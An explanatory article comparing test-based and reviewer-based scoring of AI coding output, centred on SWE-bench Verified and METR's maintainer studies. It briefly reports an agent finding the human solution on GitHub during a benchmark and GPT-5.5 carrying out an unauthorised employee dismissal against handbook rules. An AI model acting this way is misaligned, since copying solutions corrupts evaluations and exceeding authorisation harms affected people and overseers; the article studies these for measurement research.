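# Holistic and Algorithmic Scoring of AI Outputs: What Each Measures and How Scores Change Between Them

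## Tests, overall judgements and what each reports

People who build or study AI systems commonly score their output in two ways. In algorithmic scoring, a program runs a fixed procedure on the output, such as a set of test cases, and the result is the score. In holistic scoring, a judge decides how good the whole output is, often by deciding whether anyone would accept it as finished work. The two scores can conflict. Most of the evidence on how often they do, and why, comes from software, where projects have long used both tests and human review.

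METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source library for the programming language JavaScript. The library's developers wanted a function that cuts a piece out of a text while counting characters as a reader sees them. (A computer may store a single family emoji as several codes, so a careless cut can split it.) METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave the job to an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools. The agent's function passed all 26 test cases that came with the human version. METR's staff then reviewed the work as the library's developers would, and concluded that it was not ready to be added to the library. The agent had not tested major parts of its work, and its documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards. The code was also longer than necessary,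 partly because the agent had not used a counting function already in the library. The reviewers guessed that a person would need about 15 minutes to fix all this.

The pass and the rejection are consistent, because the pass means that the function gave the expected result on a particular set of inputs, while the rejection means that the change as a whole was not ready for use. The tests are still useful when a reviewer also judges the code, because someone reading it could easily miss a mistake with skin-tone emoji or with positions counted from the end of the text, and the 26 test cases cover both.

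The agent had submitted its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project. The code-hosting site GitHub explains in *About pull requests* that other people can discuss the change line by line while automated checks, including tests, run on it. Reviewers can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the pull request, which means accepting it into the project's main code. In ordinary practice, a change often has to pass the tests and be accepted by a maintainer, but algorithmic scoring uses the tests without the maintainer's decision.

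A maintainer can reject code that works perfectly. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists unwanted features and duplicate pull requests among the reasons for rejection, and no test of the code's behaviour could detect either. On the other hand, Google advises its reviewers to favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if flaws remain (quoted in Willison, 2019).

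### What the scorer looks at, and who the scorer is

Discussions of scoring often confuse what the scorer looks at (a list of separate properties or the whole piece of work) with who or what the scorer is (a program, a language model or a person). Knowing one does not settle the other.

Unit tests check listed properties by running a small piece of code on set inputs and comparing the result with the expected one, and a program does the scoring. A rubric is a list of written criteria, sometimes weighted, that either a person or a model can apply. A criterion is blocking if failing it makes the whole output fail. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output, either against a rubric or with a single overall verdict. In pairwise preference, a person or model sees two outputs and picks the better one. This compares the outputs as wholes, but the winner may still be unusable.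 An accept-or-reject decision judges the whole output against an absolute standard. A person usually makes this decision, though CodeRabbit, an AI code review tool, can approve pull requests itself if a project has turned on automatic approvals.

The word "holistic" came into scoring from essay marking. Coward (1950), in *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, compared "atomistic" marking, which scores the parts of an essay separately, with "wholistic" marking of its total merit. This may be the first time the term was applied to essays in print, according to *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019).

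Haswell and Elliot define holistic scoring strictly, as giving a single mark for the whole and no separate marks for its aspects. By that definition, METR's review of the stdlib-js function was something of a hybrid. The reviewers scored each pull request 0 or 1 on a rubric of five kinds of fault, and any one fault made it unacceptable. But the fifth kind was any other code quality problem that would probably prevent a merge, so reviewers could also judge the pull request as a whole.

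Studies of essay marking have sometimes changed either the scorer or what is scored while holding the other fixed. Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading of the American History Advanced Placement*, had the same four readers mark essays with a single score and with multiple scores, so only what they scored changed. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, compared human scores for separate aspects of an essay with scores from a program, e-rater. Comparing unit tests with maintainers' judgements changes both at once, because a person replaces the program and judges the whole code change instead of a list of tests. If the two scores differ, the size of the difference alone cannot show which substitution produced it.

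### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The algorithmic score that comes up most often in this subject is from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The tasks come from a larger collection, *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from twelve open-source Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the smaller set, which 93 software developers had helped screen for vague issues and unfair tests.

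For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the human fix. It sees neither the tests nor the human fix, which is the reference solution the benchmark's designers set the tests against. One task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the correct algebra.

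The model replies with a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The scoring program restores the old code, installs the project and adds the hidden tests. Next it applies the patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the program attempts an automatic repair, and a patch that still does not fit scores zero. Finally the program runs the tests and checks the results against two lists:

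- **FAIL_TO_PASS** holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch has dealt with the issue.
- **PASS_TO_PASS** holds the tests that passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

The patch succeeds only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. In the parent collection, the median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 scores the same as a patch that does nothing. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the program runs only the tests in the files that the original fix touched.

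A model's benchmark result is its pass rate, the share of its outputs that pass the fixed tests. The holistic counterpart is its acceptance rate, the share that a judge would accept for use without changes.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports fundamental problems with the benchmark's design and with contamination (models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training). The benchmark is still the natural place to begin, because METR has had maintainers review patches that the scoring program had passed, and because later benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro score patches in much the same way.

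### When the tests themselves are wrong

In describing the scoring rule, OpenAI treats a pass on the FAIL_TO_PASS tests as meaning that the patch solves the issue. But tests can pass an output that does not do what the task asked (a wrong pass, or false positive) or fail one that does (a wrong failure, or false negative).

OpenAI gives an example of a wrong failure from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for a warning about this in the exact words they chose in a discussion the model cannot see. A patch that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that retired it with a differently worded warning. Such failures happen because developers write these tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every reasonable alternative. Wrong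 passes come from gaps in the tests. If an issue describes a fault that affects three kinds of input and the tests cover only one, a patch that repairs only that one will pass.

The stdlib-js function that METR's reviewers rejected did what the request described, so passing it was correct and it was not a wrong pass. The reviewers objected to other things. Better tests can eliminate wrong passes, but even flawless tests would not prevent rejections of this kind. This difference is easy to miss when a study reports only the share of passing patches that reviewers rejected.

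Some passes cannot be classified as right or wrong because the request does not specify the behaviour in question. Another stdlib-js request was for a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The agent's version skipped empty slots and the human version did not. The tests did not cover empty slots, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the request which version was right.

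### Validity, reliability and cost

Two terms from educational testing are useful for comparing scoring methods. Reliability is the extent to which scoring the same output again gives the same score. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users think it measures.

Tests are reliable, since the same patch in the same environment should get the same result every time. But OpenAI found that some tasks in the original SWE-bench had environments so hard to set up that tests could fail whatever the patch contained, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results only for the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines. The validity of tests depends on the claim they are used to support. The 26 passes in the stdlib-js case are good evidence that the function handles text correctly, but poor evidence that the library could release it.

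A maintainer's decision is the more valid measure of whether a project would use a piece of code, because it is very nearly the thing being measured. Its weakness is reliability, since another maintainer, or the same one a month later, might decide differently. Decisions that vary in this way can reflect the quality of the work only loosely. Essay examiners dealt with this problem by combining two or more independent marks. In a later study with working maintainers, METR dealt with it by including some of the original human fixes among the patches for review, without telling the reviewers which were which. This gives a human baseline, which is the score human work gets under the same procedure. The baseline is 100 per cent under the SWE-bench tests, because the designers kept only tasks whose reference solution passed, but nobody can know it in advance under human review.

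The methods also differ in what they demand of whoever runs them.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Exactly repeatable? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | High to write and check, very low per run | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes, in an identical environment | Behaviour on the chosen inputs |
| Rubric with a human scorer | Expert time to write, then paid time for each output | Minutes to hours | No | The listed criteria, including ones a program cannot check |
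| Model judge | Computing cost for each output | Seconds to minutes | Not always, even with the same model and instructions | Whatever its instructions include, as far as the model can judge it |
| Pairwise preference | Paid time or computing cost for each pair | Depends on the scorer | No with people, not always with models | Which output is better, but not whether either is good enough |
| Maintainer's accept-or-reject decision | Skilled time for each output | Minutes to hours, often after a wait | No | The whole change and its place in the project, though hidden bugs may escape notice |

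Most of the expense of tests comes before the first run. To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers label each of 1,699 tasks, after engineers had prepared 50 examples for training and checking the labellers. After that, anyone could score a new model without paying reviewers. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, and would have to pay for more hours to score each new model. This difference is a large part of why developers report pass rates much more often than acceptance rates.

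## Why an output can pass its tests and still be rejected

Nobody can work out an acceptance rate from a pass rate alone. Two more numbers are needed: how often a judge accepts an output that passed, and how often the judge accepts one that failed. Every output either passes or fails, so

acceptance rate = P(pass) × P(accept given pass) + P(fail) × P(accept given fail)

where P stands for the probability, or the share of outputs.

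Suppose 60 per cent of a model's outputs pass their tests, and a judge would accept half of the passes and 4 per cent of the failures. The judge would then accept 31.6 per cent of all outputs (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.316). These figures are invented but realistic. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests, after a correction for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. METR also had maintainers review some failed patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

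The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why the scores differ, but it shows where the difference arises. In the example, outputs that pass the tests but are rejected by the judge take 30 points off the pass rate, and outputs that fail the tests but are accepted by the judge add back only 1.6.

### Meeting every requirement at once

A reviewer usually wants more than correct behaviour. Suppose a change must also have adequate tests of its own, be documented, follow the project's formatting rules and be easy to read. Suppose too that 70 per cent of outputs pass the benchmark's tests and that each of the four other requirements is met 80 per cent of the time, independently of everything else. Although the model does fairly well on each requirement, only about 29 per cent of its outputs (0.70 × 0.80⁴) meet all five and are acceptable.

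If the model improves until each of the four requirements holds 95 per cent of the time, acceptance doubles to 0.70 × 0.95⁴, or about 57 per cent. The pass rate is still 70 per cent, so anyone following only the benchmark would see no progress.

This result depends heavily on the requirements being independent of each other. An agent that writes documentation may also be more likely to write tests. In the extreme case, the same 80 per cent of outputs meet all four requirements and the rest meet none, so acceptance is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 per cent. The faults could also fall on different outputs, so that nearly every output has one. The table shows these cases, assuming that passing the tests is unrelated to the other four requirements.

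| How the four further requirements go together | Acceptance if each holds 80% of the time | Acceptance if each holds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faults overlap as little as possible | 14% | 56% |
| Independent | 29% | 57% |
| The same outputs meet all four | 56% | 67% |

Correlation between the requirements affects the acceptance rate much more for a mediocre model than for one that rarely gets anything wrong. It also changes how fast models appear to improve. The same improvement doubles the acceptance rate if the requirements are independent, but raises it by only about a fifth if they are fully correlated. If passing the tests can also be correlated with the other requirements, the five separate rates in the 80 per cent case are compatible with any acceptance rate from 0 to 70 per cent. A study that reports how often each fault occurs therefore also has to report how often outputs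 have no faults.

In METR's earlier study of agent-written changes, reviewers looked for five kinds of fault. All 15 changes they reviewed had at least three kinds, and 60 per cent had at least four. Except for faults in core functionality, each kind was about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. That is roughly what one would expect if passing the tests were independent of meeting the other requirements, but only four of the 15 changes passed, so the evidence is weak.

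Reviewers can also miss some requirements. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), an agent makes a second change on top of either human or agent code. In one example, both original versions pass their tests, but the second change works only on the human version. Verbosity and structural complexity do not fully explain such differences, which often come from subtler behaviour. A maintainer who looks for long or tangled code could therefore accept the version that will cause problems later.

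### Averages and thresholds

In the 80 per cent example, the average output meets 3.9 of the five requirements (78 per cent), but only 29 per cent of outputs are acceptable. An average lets strength on one requirement make up for weakness on another, which a threshold does not allow.

A rubric for a web page that takes payments might have ten equally weighted items. One version of the page meets nine of them but writes customers' card numbers to a public log. Another is secure and works, but meets only seven because its wording is clumsy, its documentation is thin and its layout is dated. The first version gets the higher average score, even though nobody could responsibly put it online.

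*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) scores the same outputs by the share of criteria met and by whether every criterion was met. The benchmark has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers, with about four criteria per task, and a model judge marks each criterion as met or not. Google's Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 per cent of the criteria on average, but met every criterion 24.0 per cent of the time. The leaderboard uses the lower figure because the experts included only criteria that finished work must meet.

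The 24 per cent is surprisingly high. If every task had four criteria and the model met each one independently 39.5 per cent of the time, it would meet all four in only about 2.4 per cent of attempts. Part of the difference is due to tasks that have a single criterion. The rest is due to criteria tending to be met or missed together, at least partly because some tasks are easier than others.

Longer lists of criteria make the contrast sharper. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Programs check an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent did anything the handbook forbids. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2 per cent of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 21.9 per cent of trials and missed at most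 one in about 46 per cent.

Panavas and colleagues argue against giving credit for these near misses, because the criterion an agent misses is often an approval or a limit on what it may do. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise an involuntary dismissal, and a vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone. In every trial they examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, including revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure, and doing the paperwork properly could not make up for the missing authorisation.

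A strict threshold, however, gives a trivial omission the same weight as an unauthorised dismissal, so it is a good guide to usability only if everything on the list is essential. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes several current benchmarks that therefore combine the two approaches. FrontierCode, whose tasks come from maintainers, gives a weighted score for matters such as test quality and codebase conventions, but failing any blocking criterion sets the score to zero. SWE-Atlas separates mandatory rubric items from some that serve only as feedback. Vibe Code Bench, which tests web applications, passes a workflow if at least 90 per cent of its steps succeed and then averages over workflows. A ten-step workflow can therefore pass even if its payment step is broken, provided the other nine succeed.

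The gap between an agent's average score on sub-criteria and its all-or-nothing score equals the share of tasks it fails multiplied by the average credit it earns on those failures. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research tasks, found gaps of 21.7 to 35.9 points, with the widest for weaker models. Stronger agents had smaller gaps because they failed less often. When they did fail, they earned more credit than weaker agents, about 65 per cent compared with 52 per cent, which does not fit the paper's explanation that a strong agent either solves the whole task or misses cleanly.

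Scoring can be all-or-nothing without being holistic. SWE-bench Verified and HANDBOOK.md, for example, both apply a strict threshold without a judge. Vidgen and colleagues note that averages reward partial progress, which makes them useful in training.

### Level, trend and ranking

A benchmark's pass rate can be a misleading measure of how good a model is, how fast models are improving, or which of two models is better. An error in one of these measures doesn't imply an error in the others.

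Write *a* for the chance that the judge accepts a pass and *b* for the chance that the judge accepts a failure. The identity then becomes

acceptance rate = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × pass rate

If *a* and *b* are the same for every model, the graph of acceptance rate against pass rate is a straight line. With the earlier values of 0.50 and 0.04, each 10-point increase in pass rate adds 4.6 points to the acceptance rate. The pass rate then overstates acceptance and rises by more points, but it ranks the models in the same order, provided the judge is more likely to accept an output that passes than one that fails. The order can change only if *a* or *b* differs between models. The invented models below show all three effects, with *b* set to zero for simplicity.

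| Model | Pass rate | Share of passes the judge accepts | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old version | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Model A, new version | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 49% |

The two measures of Model A differ in both level and trend. The new version has a pass rate of 80 per cent, up 40 points, and an acceptance rate of 40 per cent, up 20 points. Both rates have doubled, however, and the judge accepts the same share of passing outputs as before. A wider gap in percentage points therefore doesn't prove that developers are neglecting what the tests leave out. To find that out, one has to check whether judges are accepting a smaller share of passing outputs. Model B has a lower pass rate than Model A but a higher acceptance rate.

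In its study of maintainers, METR reports strong evidence of a difference in level but only weak evidence of a difference in trend. It explicitly says it is not arguing against using benchmarks to compare models.

Rankings sometimes change with the scoring rule. In HANDBOOK.md, GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.8 at its default setting by 21.5 to 18.9 per cent when an output must meet every criterion, but Opus leads by about 41 to 32 per cent when one miss is allowed. GPT-5.5's failures evidently tend to involve several criteria at once. By contrast, a model that met each of 13 criteria independently 89 per cent of the time would meet all of them in 22 per cent of trials and miss at most one in 57 per cent. In APEX-Agents, however, all eight models come in the same order by average as by threshold, apart from a tie. In both papers, the criteria stay the same and only the way they are combined changes.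 Replacing a program with a human grader could have a larger effect.

### When acceptance is higher than the pass rate

The acceptance rate can also be higher than the pass rate. This happens when accepted failures outnumber rejected passes. Suppose 40 per cent of outputs pass, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the passes and 30 per cent of the failures. The accepted passes are 36 per cent of all outputs and the accepted failures are 18 per cent, so the acceptance rate is 54 per cent.

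An output can also fail its tests and still be accepted. This happens when the tests are too strict and the judge asks for little beyond what they were meant to check. Web agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites, seem to be such a case. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared rule-based scoring with experts' verdicts on whether agents had succeeded, and found that the rules consistently underestimated success. For GPT-4o, the rule-based figure was 16.7 per cent lower than the experts' on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on mock websites, and 18.5 per cent lower on a visual version of it. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL ranked above GPT-4o under the rules but below it under the experts' verdicts. The experts were judging success at the task, so they had fewer reasons to reject an output that passed than a maintainer does when reviewing code.

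*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that faults in WebArena's text matching inflate agents' scores by 5.2 per cent, which seems to contradict the comparison with experts. Both findings can be right, because a crude text match can pass a wrong answer that happens to contain the expected words and fail a right answer phrased differently. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of particular faults, whereas the comparison with experts gives the net result for particular agents.

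In software, tests can also wrongly fail a patch by requiring details the task never mentioned. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) set out to detect such tests automatically. On the tasks it flagged, 61 per cent of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed once the tests were relaxed. These patches may still be unfit to merge, so a maintainer would not necessarily accept them.

The balance may also shift as models improve. When models fail less often, judges have fewer failures to overrule, which shrinks the second term of the identity. But a larger share of a strong model's remaining failures may come from bad tests, because the model has already solved most of the fair tasks. METR's low figure of one issue in 27 came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so it may not hold for the models of late 2026.

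### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1950s. They use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, and "construct validity" for how well a test measures it. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on a mathematics benchmark matters only as an indicator of that.

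Content validity, one part of construct validity, is the extent to which a test covers all the important aspects of the construct. The model with four untested requirements is an example of poor content validity, because the tests cover only one of five conditions. Criterion validity, another part, is the extent to which scores agree with an outside standard, which for code can be a maintainer's decision. The values of *a* and *b* in the identity describe that agreement.

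*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Exact matching against a correct answer contributed to the score in 81.3 per cent and human ratings in 13.0 per cent. In 61.2 per cent, the designers defined what they were measuring as a combination of several abilities, and the review recommends measuring each of these separately. Separate scores would show whether a model that fails overall wrote incorrect code or poor documentation, but not how often it gets everything right at once.

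Only 5.7 per cent of those benchmarks concerned code generation, and the review stops at 2024. Berndt and colleagues examine nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present their models in autumn 2026. Of the eight with enough information to analyse, seven report a pass rate, in some cases alongside a rubric score. Berndt and colleagues describe what the benchmarks are meant to measure in broad terms, such as "software engineering capability", and warn that a benchmark under-represents such a construct if it leaves out aspects of it. But for six of the eight they had to infer the label, because the designers had not stated one clearly. This weakens any charge that the designers overclaimed, but it also leaves readers unable to tell what a good score is supposed to show. Berndt and colleagues do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

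In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) multiplies the share of validity kept at each stage of an evaluation. If writing the tasks loses 30 per cent of the validity, simulating users loses 20 per cent and judging the results loses 25 per cent, then 42 per cent remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The arithmetic resembles the all-requirements calculation but has a weaker basis, because a reviewer can count the outputs with adequate documentation, while "70 per cent valid" has no such plain meaning. The model, which Caban presents as a heuristic, is useful for showing that errors accumulate but poorly suited to correcting a score.

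### What a complete test would need

Zhu and colleagues say that a sound test should give a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. If success means that a judge would accept the work, the judge must accept every pass (*a* = 1) and no failures (*b* = 0). A test can fall short of this standard even when its pass rate equals the judge's acceptance rate. If 60 per cent of outputs pass, a judge who accepts 80 per cent of the passes and 30 per cent of the failures also accepts 60 per cent overall, but disagrees with the tests on 24 per cent of outputs.

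To meet this standard, the tests would have to check everything that could lead the judge to reject the work, accept every acceptable way of doing the task, and fail any output that misses an essential requirement. The task would also have to require the ability being measured. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38 per cent on the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because doing nothing counted as success on requests that were meant to be impossible.

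A weaker condition is enough for some purposes. Medical statisticians have long asked when a cheap early measurement, such as blood pressure, can stand in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies this question to scores for AI agents. A criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 requires, roughly, that knowing a patient's treatment does not improve the prediction of the outcome once the early measurement is known. For code, the equivalent is that knowing which model wrote a patch does not help predict the maintainer's decision once the test result is known. In that case *a* and *b* are the same for all models, the pass rate ranks them correctly, and a single round of human review is enough to convert pass rates into acceptance rates. Developers could check this by having maintainers review a sample of patches from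 each new model.

Some work can be tested more completely than other work. One APEX-Agents task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and checking that number covers nearly everything the requester wants. Documentation is much harder to test, as METR points out, because it is free text and no simple test case can establish that it is good. Standards also vary between projects. The first two projects METR studied are large and mature, with strict rules on formatting, documentation and testing. A test that captured all of those rules would fail code that would be acceptable in a smaller project.

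## The same code changes scored by tests and by reviewers

To measure how often reviewers accept code that passes its tests, a study needs tests and reviewers to score the same changes. In a study published in August 2025, METR staff reviewed 15 changes by one AI model. In another METR study, published in March 2026, four working maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 by people.

### Fifteen changes by one agent

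The August study started from 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs for tests. The issues came from an earlier trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced developers, so METR knew how long a person had needed for each one, which ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours. METR used only issues whose human author had written tests, starting with the quickest. It gave each issue to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with simple tools for editing files and running commands. METR discarded several runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

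On average, the agent's code passed all the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. The staff then picked one run at random for each of the 18 issues and had time to review 15 of them. They judged none of the 15 fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the pass rate among the reviewed changes was 27 per cent, lower than the 38 per cent average.

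The table shows how common each of the five kinds of fault was. The counts in brackets follow from METR's percentages.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% (11) | 25% (1) |
| Major parts of the work untested | 91% (10) | 100% (4) |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% (8 of 9) | 75% (3) |
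| Formatting or type errors | 73% (8) | 75% (3) |
| Other code quality problems | 64% (7) | 50% (2) |

(Two of the issues needed no documentation.)

One of the four changes that passed the tests had a fault in its core functionality, which makes it a wrong pass. The four had 13 faults in total. Every change in the study had at least three, so one of the four must have had four faults and the others three each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, but a reviewer who ignored that would still have rejected them all, because each had at least two other faults.

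Some of these faults may be due as much to the agent's instructions as to the model. The instructions told the agent to run the project's formatting checks and test its work, but didn't mention documentation. METR's staff had spent only a few hours on the instructions, and think project-specific ones with good examples might narrow the gap.

### Inside the text-slicing function

The passing change with four faults is the stdlib-js function that cuts a piece out of a text. Only its core functionality was sound.

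The human version counts the characters with a function the library already had. It converts negative positions, which count from the end of the text, into positions counted from the start. Then it reads the text one character at a time, copies the characters in the requested range and stops where the range ends.

The agent's version first raises an error if any of its three inputs has the wrong type. It then lists every boundary between characters, adds one to the number of boundaries to get the number of characters, converts negative positions and makes a single cut. METR judged the two versions functionally identical but the type checks redundant. The agent's code also has a branch for text with zero characters, which can never run because the count is always at least one. That branch could not make a test of the function's results fail, but a maintainer and everyone who later worked on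 the file would still have to read it.

This change needed an estimated 15 minutes of repair, the least of the four that passed the tests. The average was 26 minutes for those four and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average, so 26 minutes is about a third of the job. If that is right, the agent had done roughly two-thirds of the work when it passed the tests, though someone would also have to spend time finding what was missing. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's change with the human one, without asking the original developers.

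Test results also didn't reliably show how much work remained. In one of the hypothesis tasks, a user wanted the library to generate example values for a type alias, which is a second name for an existing type. The agent's version generated values for the underlying type, but it failed two tests because it ignored any special rule a user had registered for the alias. The reviewers estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. They estimated 30 minutes for the stdlib-js function that applies an operation to each element of an array, although it had passed all its tests.

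### How much four rejections can show

Reviewers rejected all four of the agent's changes that passed their tests, but a sample this small is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 60 per cent. At that rate, four rejections in a row would still happen in about one sample in 40 (0.4⁴ = 0.026), the conventional cut-off for a 95 per cent interval. Counting all 15 rejected changes lowers the limit to about 22 per cent. But 11 of those had failed their tests and had faults in their core functionality, so nobody would have expected a reviewer to accept them. Tests and reviewers disagreed only on the other four. METR's main chart originally showed a zero-width interval around zero, an error METR corrected the next day.

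The reviews also have weaknesses. The reviewers didn't maintain either project, and they knew that an agent had written the code. They didn't review the human-written versions in the same way, so we can't tell how many of those they would have rejected.

### Four maintainers and five models

The March study dealt with most of these problems. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush wrote it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. The three projects are among the 12 in SWE-bench Verified, and the study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Pass rates on the 95 were close to those on the full set.

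The AI-written patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed all 265 usable patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, plus 31 that had failed. They also reviewed the original human fixes for a random half of the issues.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project from when the issue was open. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They reviewed the patches in batches, with no issue appearing twice in a batch, and the researchers found no sign that seeing an issue again made a maintainer harsher or more lenient. That check covers 329 reviewed patches, but the study's other counts add up to only 312, and METR doesn't explain the difference. The blinding was imperfect because the human fixes had been part of these projects for years, so a maintainer might recognise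 one, and AI-written code has patterns that can give it away.

The review differed from the maintainers' ordinary work in two ways. The projects' automatic checks wouldn't run on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had no test results or formatting reports and knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. Normally a contributor would see a failed formatting check and fix it, perhaps before a maintainer looked at the patch, so some of the faults in this study might have been fixed early. The researchers also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the AI patches, because missing tests were the most common fault in the August study.

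The tasks in the March sample were also much smaller. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August.

### The size of the gap

METR found that the pass rate, averaged over the five models, was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches the maintainers would merge. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, and after METR corrected for this, the average gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These figures imply a pass rate of about 58 per cent and an uncorrected acceptance rate of about 23 per cent.

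The maintainers therefore accepted about 39.5 per cent of the AI patches that had passed, against 68 per cent of the human ones. The AI rate is 58 per cent of the human rate, which METR describes as roughly half. Maintainers who accept 39.5 per cent of patches would reject four in a row by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so the August result doesn't conflict with this one.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It supports this with the failed patches that maintainers did review, among which the tests had wrongly failed a patch on only one issue in 27. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent, and METR had not chosen the patches at random. But even a rate of 19 per cent would raise the overall acceptance rate only from 23 to about 31 per cent, far below the 58 per cent of patches that passed the tests.

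METR also converted both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing successfully.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
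| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are fragile because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, and the fitted curves often reach the 50 per cent point where there are few tasks or none. METR relies only on the broad finding that horizons are much longer when scored by tests than by maintainers.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

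For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason, which could be that the patch failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or resolved the issue with code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 per cent.

If a rating above 80 per cent counts as success, the uncorrected gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. So nearly a third of the original gap came from patches that the maintainers considered almost finished, and the rest came from patches with more serious shortcomings.

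In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), a Hacker News discussion, a commenter called kqr read METR's chart as showing that about a quarter of the passing patches failed to solve the problem. On that reading, those patches should not have passed. It is harder to say whether a pass was wrong when the reviewer's complaint is about style. Another commenter lost some confidence in the findings after seeing that a maintainer had objected to a comment in the code. A third replied sarcastically, implying that letting such things through does harm a codebase.

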